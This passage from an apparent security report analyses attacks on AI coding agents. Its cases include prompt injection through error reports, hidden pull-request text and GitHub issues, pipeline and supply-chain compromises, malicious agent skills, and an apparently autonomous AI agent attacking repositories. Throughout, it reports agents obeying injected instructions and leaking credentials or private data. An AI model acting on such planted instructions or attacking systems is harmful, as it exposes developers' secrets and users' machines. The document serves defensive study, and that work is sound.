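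In the GitHub demonstration, the model had to read the private data and then publish it. Here it had to make only one mistake, because the package, once running, was an ordinary program with the developer's permissions and needed no further help from the model. Tenet says such a program could collect data including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and send it to an attacker. The error report was the untrusted source, and the agent's ability to run commands gave access to both the private data and the sink.

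Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that accepted injected reports. This counts the places where an attacker could plant a fake error, but many of those organizations may not have an agent that reads Sentry, or may not let it run commands. Tenet also reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time against popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Without the number of attempts on each agent, this rate doesn't show which of them was safer.

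Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on its fake errors. It calls this controlled testing, but says that agents ran its code at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, and Muncaster refers to more than 100 "real-world targets". The tests therefore seem to have reached working systems outside Tenet's lab. This was a demonstration using the researchers' own package, and the press accounts don't report any criminal use of the method.

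The agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This is evidence against relying on the simplest defence, a warning in the agent's instructions. Firewalls and monitoring software may well miss the attack too, because each step uses access that the developer legitimately has. But a developer who has to approve each command could refuse this one, and a sandbox that blocks unknown network addresses could stop the package from downloading or from sending anything out. Tenet therefore overstates the threat when it calls the attack invisible to every security control.

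Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one specific string from the attack, but such a filter stops little beyond exact copies.

### A pull request with hidden text

The attacker may also be someone with legitimate access to part of a company's systems. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, planning work and running build pipelines, and Microsoft provides an official MCP server for it. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that a contributor to one project could use a pull request to obtain data from another project.

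*Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by the security company Secure.com, explains that a pull request's description can contain text that the web page doesn't display but that the MCP server passes to an agent word for word. Reading the pull request carefully in a browser gives no protection, because the reviewer sees only a short, tidy description and not the attacker's instructions that their agent receives.

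In Manifold's demonstration, a reviewer asked an agent to review such a pull request. The agent started a release pipeline in a project where the attacker had no rights, opened a confidential wiki page and copied its contents into a comment on the attacker's pull request. Manifold confirmed the attack with Claude Code and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The pull request's description was the untrusted source, the wiki page held the private data and the comment was the sink. Starting the pipeline was itself harmful, since a release can change a system that customers are using.

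The attacker could read the comment because they had opened the pull request, so the data leaked even though the sink wasn't public. A company that looks only for ways to send data to the internet would miss this flow.

Underhill (2026) points out in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent reaches sensitive data with the developer's permissions. This favours the attacker, because reviewers are often senior and have access to many projects. An agent whose token covered only the project under review could not have opened the other project's wiki. The attack would need even less from the victim if a company ran its review agent automatically on each new pull request.

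Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft's server applied it to pipeline output and wiki pages but not to pull request descriptions. Extending it to the descriptions would be an obvious improvement, but it may not be enough. Spotlighting relies on the model to follow the markers, and Tenet's agents did not follow a plain instruction to ignore untrusted data.

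Manifold reported the problem to Microsoft, which acknowledged it and began assessing it. No fix was available when *Invisible Ink* appeared on 22 July.

### Why opening a folder became a decision about trust

In all four demonstrations, the agent fetched hostile text from an online service. A project's own files can be just as dangerous, and an agent may read some of them before the developer types a request.

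Opening a folder of source code used to be fairly safe. A simple text editor just displayed the files, so the code could do harm only when someone built or ran it. This changed as editors began to read project settings that could start other programs. Since 2021, Microsoft's VS Code editor has asked users whether they trust a folder's authors before it turns on such features.

A project's settings can determine which MCP servers a coding agent starts, which commands it runs at certain moments and which actions it can take without approval. The agent's ordinary code applies these settings, so an attacker who controls them doesn't have to manipulate the model. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md does work through the model, but like a skill, it is expected to contain instructions, so an attacker doesn't have to disguise them as other content.

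Claude Code therefore asks the developer whether to trust an unfamiliar folder. Two flaws, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, let a project act before the developer had answered. The first let a project run code on the developer's machine. The second let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic to a server the attacker chose. That traffic included the developer's API key, which lets its holder use Anthropic's models at the developer's expense.

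In the second flaw, the settings file was the untrusted source, the key was the private data and the attacker's server was the sink. The leak needed no prompt injection, since the model did not have to process any input. The security company Check Point described both flaws in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65 of Claude Code.

These were mistakes in the order of operations, and an update could correct them. The developer still has to decide whether to trust the project, often with little information. An informed decision would require reading the settings and instruction files first, but many developers open an unfamiliar project in an agent because they want help understanding it. The decision also covers later changes to the folder, such as a colleague's new version of the instruction file that the developer downloads the next day.

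Project files remained a concern after these fixes. In mid-2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a program that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack through a repository. In October, Forever Security reported a case involving an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder.

Asking whether to trust a folder works particularly badly for a Downloads folder. Trusting a project folder roughly means trusting the people who maintain the project, but nobody maintains a Downloads folder, and the browser fills it with files from unrelated websites. If an agent starts there and accepts an instruction file from one website as guidance, that file can influence what the agent does with everything else in the folder.

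### The dispute over responsibility

Vendors have sometimes left their users to deal with these attacks. Cursor's reply to Zenity Labs put the responsibility on the people who install MCP servers. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company knows whether its Jira tickets come from its own engineers or from the public, and Cursor doesn't. The company also decides whether to turn on auto-run and which credentials the agent can access.

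Sentry's position is different because it doesn't make the agent. Its service has to accept reports from unknown browsers, and it can't list every sentence that might mislead a model. The agent turns a sentence in a report into a command on someone's machine. Tenet Security partly agrees, since it calls the failure to separate data from instructions a limitation of the models themselves. But it also blames Sentry's MCP server for returning strangers' text to agents as though it were trusted output.

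Researchers reply that the users in these cases did nothing unusual. They connected well-known tools and asked for the kind of help those tools advertise. Zenity Labs says auto-run is common because approving every tool call is exhausting. A vendor can't reasonably rely on a safety procedure as the main protection if most people can't keep it up for a whole working day. In the Azure DevOps case, even a careful reviewer could not see the hostile text on the page.

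Both sides have an interest in how these attacks are classified. A vendor that calls an attack a configuration problem avoids an expensive redesign and an embarrassing entry in a list of vulnerabilities. Invariant Labs, Tenet and Zenity Labs are in the business of securing agents, and they benefit from problems that no ordinary patch can fix. Their demonstrations are still useful evidence, but claims such as "invisible to every security control" deserve some suspicion.

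Some products failed to provide protection they had promised, and the cases are easier to judge if these flaws are considered separately. Claude Code asked the user for trust but acted before the user answered. Cursor's External-File Protection setting didn't stop the program from reading external files. Microsoft protected some of its server's tools against injected text but not an important one. Users could not have corrected any of these flaws by being more careful, so the vendors should fix them.

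Responsibility is harder to assign in the GitHub and Sentry cases because each product worked as its maker intended. Several parties share it, and each can take measures the others can't. The agent's maker chooses the defaults, including whether a command needs approval and whether it runs in a sandbox. The operator of the service behind the MCP server can tell which text came from outsiders and could label it. The company using the agent decides which tools to combine and what each token can access. Cursor and Sentry were right that they could not solve the problem alone, but each was still responsible for the protections it could provide.

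The way the industry records flaws makes this harder. A CVE entry works best for a fault in one product that one update can fix, such as either of the Claude Code flaws. A dangerous combination of sound products has no obvious entry and no version number that marks it as fixed. Even Manifold's finding of a specific gap in Microsoft's server had no CVE number when *Invisible Ink* appeared. A company that relied on CVE entries then could have learned about both Claude Code flaws and still let its reviewers' agents read hidden instructions in Azure DevOps.

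## AI agents in automated build pipelines

In the attacks described so far, a developer had asked an agent for help and could have refused its next step. Many projects also run agents in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test, build and publish software when code or issues change. In a pipeline, an event such as a new issue starts the agent. If a stranger opens an issue, the agent may read it and act on it when no maintainer is there to intervene.

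Most of the public cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. Developers define a project's automatic jobs in files called workflows, and GitHub runs each job on a temporary machine. AI agents now run in thousands of public workflows, according to *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud-security company Wiz.

Nobody is present in an automated pipeline to approve an agent's tool calls, so the workflow has to allow them in advance. Pipelines also often hold the tokens that publish a project's releases, which many users install automatically. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing injections against these fully automated pipelines. The framework runs real workflows in short-lived repositories instead of simulating the agent's tool calls.

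### Issues that manipulated an agent

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, gave the weakness its name. It occurs in workflows that paste text from an issue, pull request or commit message (the note attached to a code change) into a model's prompt and also give the model tools and a powerful token. Aikido's main example was an agent that sorted incoming issues in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The researchers copied the agent's workflow to a private repository, supplied test credentials and filed an issue with hidden instructions. The agent edited the issue to include the credentials.

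That agent could run only four commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. These were enough to leak data, because the agent could write it to the public issue.

Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, but had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) repeated Aikido's description of its work as the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline, although the demonstration took place in a copy of the real workflow.

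On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run shell commands. Two months later, attackers released an unauthorized version of Cline. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in the workflow and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

The workflow had limited permissions. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, and the only other secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's models. But workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of downloaded files that saves time between runs. An attacker who got the agent to run code could plant altered files in the cache and wait for the workflow that published Cline's nightly test version to load them. That workflow held Cline's publishing tokens. These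 tokens could also publish the normal version, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher or a package, not to a type of release.

Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and spent five weeks trying to get an answer. He made it public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

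The release differed from the previous version only in an added script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, on the user's machine. So the attack installed an AI agent and probably also began through one. The release stayed up for about eight hours before Cline replaced it with version 2.4.0. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* puts the number of affected systems at roughly 4,000, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline considers the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That fairly describes what happened, but whoever held the token could have published almost anything.

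The entry point is less certain than many accounts suggest. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) lists test issues that an attacker's account opened and closed on 31 January. This evidence makes the issue-sorting agent the most likely route. If the theft happened then, it came before Khan's public disclosure, when Cline had not answered his private report.

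### Agents as instruments and as attackers

In two cases from 2025, attackers gained access by ordinary means and only then tried to use AI agents. One case involved the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Its build configuration contained a GitHub token with more access than it needed. On 13 July, an attacker used that access to add code to the extension's public repository, and the automatic release process included the code in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July.

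JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code added to the extension was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent on the user's computer and tell it to wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources. The pipeline's checks let this code through. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that a syntax error kept it from running and tells users to update to version 1.85.0.

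The other case, an attack on Nx, did far more damage. Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects and is installed about 6 million times a week. Its maintainers had a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests by putting each title straight into a shell script, which could then run any commands the title contained. No language model was involved at this stage. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* gives the timeline. The flaw appeared on 21 August 2025, and Khan, who later found the Cline flaw, pointed it out publicly that evening. The maintainers tried to undo the change that introduced it the next day, but the workflow remained reachable, and on 24 August an attacker used it to steal Nx's npm token.

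Two days later the attacker published malicious versions of Nx (20.9.0 to 20.12.0 and 21.5.0 to 21.8.0) and several related packages. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, they were available for four hours. Once installed, the packages gathered credentials and uploaded them to public repositories they created in the victims' GitHub accounts. They also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with approval prompts turned off and asked them to list files that might contain secrets.

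Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 10,767.

The victims' AI tools contributed little to the attack. GitGuardian identified 366 systems where the malware targeted these tools, and they produced the requested list on only 95. GitGuardian attributes much of this to the tools' refusals, but Wiz's breakdown suggests that luck and default settings also mattered. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its attempts, and in many other cases the tools searched only the Nx folder and returned harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the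 20,000 leaked files, compared with over 2,000 in the leak as a whole, so the malware's ordinary code collected most of the valid secrets. These results are from August 2025, and later models may search more skilfully or refuse more often.

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an attacker that was apparently an AI agent scanned public GitHub repositories for weak workflows, according to StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects build pipelines. The attacker's GitHub account, hackerbot-claw, described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. It ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted, including that of the security scanner Trivy (InfoQ, 2026). Robinson (2026) issued a high-severity warning, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, through the Open Source Security Foundation.

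At least one of these attacks exploited the same feature as the Nx theft, a trigger that gives a workflow the project's permissions even when a stranger's pull request starts it. According to The Next Web, the bot also tried prompt injection on a project that used Claude to review contributions, but Claude refused to follow the injected instructions. The Nx flaw was three days old when an attacker used it. If agents can search for such flaws continuously, maintainers will probably have even less time to fix them.

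### Who may start the agent

The simplest defence is to run the agent only for people the project already trusts. Daelman notes that, by default, the GitHub components for Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggered them has write access to the repository. A setting can open them to everyone, and Cline had used it. With that setting on, Aikido could almost always get Claude's component to leak a powerful token, even when the agent fetched an outsider's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt.

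GitHub's newer system for running agents has a similar rule for code. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, pull requests from forks, which are copies of a project in other people's accounts, don't start the agent unless the maintainers allow it. Maintainers can weaken this protection by changing the defaults. Wiz found non-default configurations that let any outsider get past the trigger rules. It also found dangerous settings in some widely followed repositories.

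A trigger rule checks who started the run, which isn't always the person who wrote the text. If a maintainer asks the agent to look at a stranger's issue, the run passes the check and the agent reads the stranger's text. Some projects also want an agent because they receive too many reports from strangers. Trigger rules are still useful because they limit how often an attacker can try, but developers have to design the rest of the pipeline on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes reach the model.

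### What the tokens allow

The permissions on a job's tokens limit the damage a successful injection can do. Nx's repository still used an old GitHub default that gave workflow tokens both read and write access. GitHub made read-only the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones. The publishing workflow exposed the npm token when it ran from an altered branch, which the attacker could not have created with a read-only token.

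Giving the exposed workflow read-only access to the code didn't protect Cline, because that workflow shared a cache with one that had more permissions. Cline has stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with a token that can't publish the normal releases.

Cline and Nx have both replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from an approved workflow and issues a credential for that run alone. Cline's stolen token still worked eight days after the company thought it had revoked it, whereas a credential issued for a single run would have expired by then. An attacker who took over the publishing workflow could still release software, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

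Nx's genuine packages carried a signed record of the workflow that built them. The malicious packages lacked this record, which helped the maintainers identify them, but npm installed them anyway.

A job that reads outside text should hold no secrets, because it is hard to block every way of reading them. After seeing injection attempts in public repositories, Microsoft (2026) began investigating and found an example in Anthropic's GitHub component for Claude Code. The component could remove credentials from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but its file-reading tool lacked equivalent protection and could reach the workflow's Anthropic key, and possibly other credentials. Anthropic closed the gap in Claude Code version 2.1.128.

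### One malicious issue in GitHub's design

GitHub's Agentic Workflows combine most of these defences. A maintainer describes a task in plain language, and a compiler turns it into a workflow with fixed permissions. The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse whatever channels it has.

In a public project, a stranger could file an issue that describes a real bug but also contains instructions for an AI agent to publish any credentials it can find and to weaken a security check in the code.

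The first job checks the role of whoever triggered the run and ends the run if the check fails. In this example the maintainers have opened the workflow to everyone, so the issue gets through. The next job cleans up the text. It turns hidden HTML comments into visible text, removes links to sites outside an approved list and shortens very long entries, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes. The hostile sentences remain because they are ordinary English.

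When the agent requests content from GitHub, an integrity filter withholds anything written by people below a set level of trust. For public repositories, the filter by default allows only content from owners, members and collaborators, so it would normally block the stranger's issue. But a trusted reviewer can approve individual items, and here a reviewer approves the issue because the bug is real.

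The agent reads the issue and, in the worst case, follows the attacker's instructions in it. It searches for credentials in its container, the isolated environment where it runs. It should find none, because a separate proxy holds the key for the language model and a separate gateway holds the keys for MCP servers. A firewall allows connections only to listed addresses, so the agent can't send files to the attacker's site. It also can't change the repository, because its access to GitHub is read-only. It can only propose a comment or a pull request, which the system saves for later.

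Once the agent has finished, a detection job uses a model with a security-focused prompt to check the agent's proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. If the proposals fail this check, the run ends before anything on GitHub has changed. Otherwise, a final job applies them. This job has a token with write access, but fixed rules limit it to the kinds and number of changes the maintainers have allowed, for example no more than three pull requests per run.

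The design separates the model that reads untrusted text from the job that can make changes. The model can't change anything directly, and the job receives only a limited set of proposals from it. In Cline's case, an agent without publishing tokens could still reach a workflow that had them. GitHub's compiler is meant to make every such handover explicit and subject to checks.

### What gets through

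The detection job is probably the least dependable layer. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent and receives much of the same material, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the detection job. Maintainers can add conventional scanners, which are good at detecting credentials but not at identifying whether a change to a login check is sensible.

In July 2026, the company Noma Security demonstrated a leak that required no credentials. Its test workflow could read an organization's other repositories, including private ones, and post comments. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. GitHub's automation assigned the issue to someone, which started the agent. The agent then copied a private repository's README, the file that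 introduces a project, into a public comment. A small change in Noma's wording defeated GitHub's guardrails against such disclosures. SiliconANGLE doesn't report whether the integrity filter was on.

Limiting the kinds of output doesn't help here, because the workflow was supposed to produce a comment. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no code fix exists. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions in the issue, but restricting the agent to the public repository would have prevented this leak, as it would have in Invariant Labs' demonstration. In March, GitHub had said it would add rules based on whether a repository is public or private, a distinction this workflow lacked.

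A harmful code change is harder to stop. In the malicious issue example, the agent might fix the reported bug correctly and weaken the security check in the same pull request. The pull request would contain no secrets or suspicious links and would make a type of change the maintainers had allowed. If the detection model missed the problem, only the human reviewer could catch it.

Strangers could already submit harmful code without the agent, but maintainers may review a pull request less carefully when it comes from their project's own agent, especially if they adopted the agent to save time. Nx already required approval from designated owners, though Strumpflohner concedes that reviews can miss important parts. Nx's manual approval of releases would stop someone with a stolen token, but not a release containing a bad change that reviewers had already accepted. If maintainers later became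 suspicious, GitHub's logs could help them trace the change back to the original issue.

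## Malicious, vulnerable and harmful skills

An agent should treat the text of a stranger's issue as data, but it is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. *SkillHarm* (2026) notes that agents often treat web pages and tool outputs as untrusted, while users expect them to follow a skill's instructions and run its scripts. A developer therefore has to decide whether to trust a skill's author before installing it.

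Reports on dangerous skills often mix three different problems:

- A malicious skill harms the person who installs it, and its author intended this.
- A vulnerable skill has an honest purpose, but its design gives attackers an opening.
- A harmful skill does what it promises, and helps its user harm other people.

Malicious, vulnerable and harmful skills call for different responses. A registry should remove a malicious skill as soon as it finds one. The author of a vulnerable skill can often repair it. A harmful skill may have no flaw and contain no malware, so the main protections are the registry's rules and the model's refusal to help.

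A malicious skill differs from a vulnerable one in its author's intention, which is hard to observe. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a skill as malicious if it does something like stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and if the way it is written points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. The researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 set off at least one alarm. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 by hand, comparing the skill's behavior with its documentation, and confirmed 157 as malicious, all of which the registries removed. The test is demanding, so it probably missed some malicious skills.

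*HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, introduced the notion of a harmful skill in April 2026. One example is a skill that gives step-by-step instructions for cracking passwords. The researchers also tested whether such skills make models more willing to help. They gave harmful requests to six models, one of which, GPT-5.4-Mini, also scored all the replies, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The average score was 0.27 without a skill and 0.47 when the model had first read a relevant skill. It was 0.76 when the user made no explicit harmful request and just asked for a plan to carry out the skill's purpose. The researchers had removed all the scripts, so the test measured only what the models were willing to write.

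### Hard cases

Suppose a skill collects complaints about a code library from public forums and summarises them for a developer. An attacker can post a message containing instructions for the agent and wait for someone to use the skill. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a technical report from Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), describes this attack and treats such skills as vulnerable, not malicious. That seems right, although a skill's author can't fix the vulnerability without removing the skill's purpose. The danger depends on the agent's other tools.

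A skill that deploys software may need a powerful cloud credential. This is weak evidence that the skill is malicious, because most skills need some kind of privileged access. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found signs of it in about 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Comparing the access with the skill's stated purpose is more useful, since a weather skill, for example, has no reason to use a cloud credential. A deployment skill that isn't malicious can still be vulnerable if it handles the credential carelessly, such as by having the agent print it.

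Some skills describe attacks to warn against them. One listed on skills.sh teaches developers about security flaws in AI applications. According to skills.sh's *owasp-llm-top-10* (2026), Snyk's scanner rated it a medium risk because a reference file shows code that fetches a web page and summarises it, an example the file labels "Wrong". The skill is neither malicious nor, on this evidence, vulnerable. A skill that quoted a real injection would be a slightly harder case, because the attacker's words would enter the agent's prompt and the model would have to treat them only as an example.

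A skill author's intent can also be unclear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included two skills among their confirmed malicious cases although they took "no malicious action per se". The skills added strange characters to everything the agent wrote and tried to persuade it to abandon its safety rules. The author may have meant this as a prank, but it was still deliberate manipulation of someone else's agent, so "malicious" is a fair label.

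Jiang and colleagues define harmful skills by the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which restrict more than attacks on other people. For example, they classify a professionally written skill for predicting deaths in intensive care as harmful because it doesn't require a clinician to review the results. About a third of the skills they call harmful give medical, legal, financial or similar advice without the required safeguards. These skills may be dangerous, but their users aren't attacking anyone. The password-cracking skill is ambiguous too, since a company might use it to test its own systems.

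### How a malicious skill attacks

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether the harmful part is in the skill's code, in its written instructions, or split between the two so that neither looks fully malicious alone. It lists 15 kinds of harmful behaviour. Nine, such as stealing credentials or installing malware, can work through either code or instructions. The other six work only through instructions because they target the agent's reasoning, for instance by secretly changing its task.

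The simplest attack hides malicious code in a script. Liu et al. and Guo et al. both describe a calculator skill whose script contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The user sees a calculator, and the agent may run the script without reading it.

A malicious skill can also do damage through the agent's ordinary tools. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that routed the agent's queries through a server the attacker controlled. The attacker could see which shares the user asked about and any session tokens in the requests.

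A skill's documentation can also lead a user or agent to run code that isn't in the skill. It lists a "prerequisite" that supposedly must be installed first, but that program is malware. Guo and colleagues found this trick in 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public sources. It works on both people and agents because real software often does need something else installed first.

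Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found three main techniques in the 76 malicious skills they confirmed:

1. The installation instructions link to malware on another site and ask the agent to install it.
2. The installation instructions contain disguised commands that send out the user's data.
3. The instructions tell the agent to turn off security measures and take risks, often with no obvious benefit to the author.

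Snyk reports that 91% of these skills used prompt injection, whereas Guo and colleagues found it "nearly absent" from their collection. The samples differ, and the definitions probably do too. Snyk's category covers any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which could include a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues count fake prerequisites separately, although they use one elsewhere as an example of prompt injection. The figures therefore don't show that attackers' methods changed between the two studies.

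### Tool poisoning

An attacker can also use an MCP server to give an agent malicious instructions. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts these instructions in a tool's description, such as to read a private file and pass its contents along in a later call. The description can influence an agent that never calls the tool, whereas most of a malicious SKILL.md reaches the model only if the agent activates the skill.

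A developer can read a skill's folder before using it. MCP tool descriptions are harder to check because the server can change them later. However, Liu and colleagues point out that skills run locally with the user's privileges, while MCP tools run on separately administered servers. MCP tools lose this advantage when the server runs on the developer's own machine.

### Why malware scanners miss prose

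Ordinary antivirus software looks for known malware and suspicious code, and a SKILL.md file that tells the reader to install a program contains neither. *From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal, 2026) describes a fake "Yahoo Finance" skill that none of VirusTotal's many antivirus engines flagged, because its folder held almost no code and the malware was on other websites. When VirusTotal checked the Mac program that the skill's instructions led to, 16 engines identified it as malicious.

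VirusTotal has a language model read the whole skill and summarise what would happen if someone followed it. Searching for suspicious phrases would work less well, because an instruction can be worded in countless ways and legitimate skills also contain instructions to install things. However, the model may be judging text that was written to mislead models.

### ClawHavoc

In February 2026, the security company Koi reported on all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. It found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The report, *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), is written in the voice of a researcher's OpenClaw agent, but the researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

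These skills had professional-looking documentation and a fake prerequisite. Many posed as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or following share prices. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. On Windows, the prerequisite was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

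Atomic Stealer can steal saved passwords, browser data, files, chat sessions, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi doesn't report what the attackers took from any particular victim.

The other six skills used different methods. Two had working search functions and a hidden backdoor that ran during normal use. Three required a fake authentication tool, and one was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the agent's stored credentials. Koi counts the three with the fake tool separately from ClawHavoc, but their Mac malware came from the same server, so the same people may have been responsible.

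By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than double the earlier number. Their share of the registry had fallen because it had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as coding agents or security scanners.

Other researchers give different totals. VirusTotal found 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub account. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 in the campaign, and OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) repeats that figure, attributing the skills to 12 accounts. These counts shouldn't be added together because the lists overlap and the researchers searched at different times.

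These counts don't measure the number of victims. OWASP reports that at the campaign's peak, five of ClawHub's seven most-downloaded skills were malware, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts, so the attackers may have faked the high ranks to make the skills look trustworthy. Even a real download didn't necessarily infect anyone, because with most ClawHavoc skills the user or agent also had to install the fake prerequisite.

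### ClawHub's response and what got past it

When the campaign began, ClawHub had no automated scanning. According to OWASP, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish. On 5 February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that 8 of their 76 confirmed malicious skills could still be installed. Three of the eight were the skills with the fake authentication tool that Koi had also identified.

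OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's language model judged benign, put warning labels on those judged suspicious, and blocked downloads of those judged malicious. It also rescanned skills daily in case they had changed. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports OpenClaw's caution that the scans are "not a silver bullet", since a carefully hidden injection could get through.

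Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the remaining skills between February and May and found five malicious ones that ClawHub had not blocked. That is few for such a large registry, but they show which kinds of attack the new checks missed.

Two of the five, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and led users or agents to Mac malware through a fake prerequisite. The method was nearly identical to ClawHavoc's, except for a new server and a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's audit passed one of them and had no verdict on the other. This failure is worse than missing a new technique, because more than 300 known malicious skills had followed the same pattern.

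Another skill, built to avoid automated scanners, delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that researchers had already linked to the earlier attacks. JFrog publicly identified the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two made money without installing malware:

- money-radar claimed to compare banks, brokers and other financial services. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.
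- letssendit had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought first, at the lowest price, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for genuine demand.

The money-radar skill is malicious because the agent presented paid recommendations as expert advice, which users had no particular reason to doubt. Its SKILL.md did mention the commission links, and such links are common on honest websites. Letssendit fits two of the three categories because it exploited the people who installed it and used their agents to mislead outside buyers.

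Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software risks. It released version 1.0 of its list for skills on 17 August 2026. Ankerholz (2026), in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*, describes the ten entries, which come down to the following:

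| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Malicious skills | A skill that looks legitimate contains a hidden attack |
| 2. Supply chain compromise | Attackers flood a registry or take over an author's account |
| 3. Over-privileged skills | A skill has more access than its purpose requires |
| 4. Insecure metadata | A skill gives a false identity or understates its permissions |
| 5. Untrusted external instructions | A skill sends the agent to outside instructions that can change |
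| 6. Weak isolation | A skill runs with all of the agent's access |
| 7. Update drift | An installed skill no longer matches a version known to be good |
| 8. Poor scanning | A mixture of prose and code gets past scanners |
| 9. No governance | A company doesn't know which skills its staff have installed |
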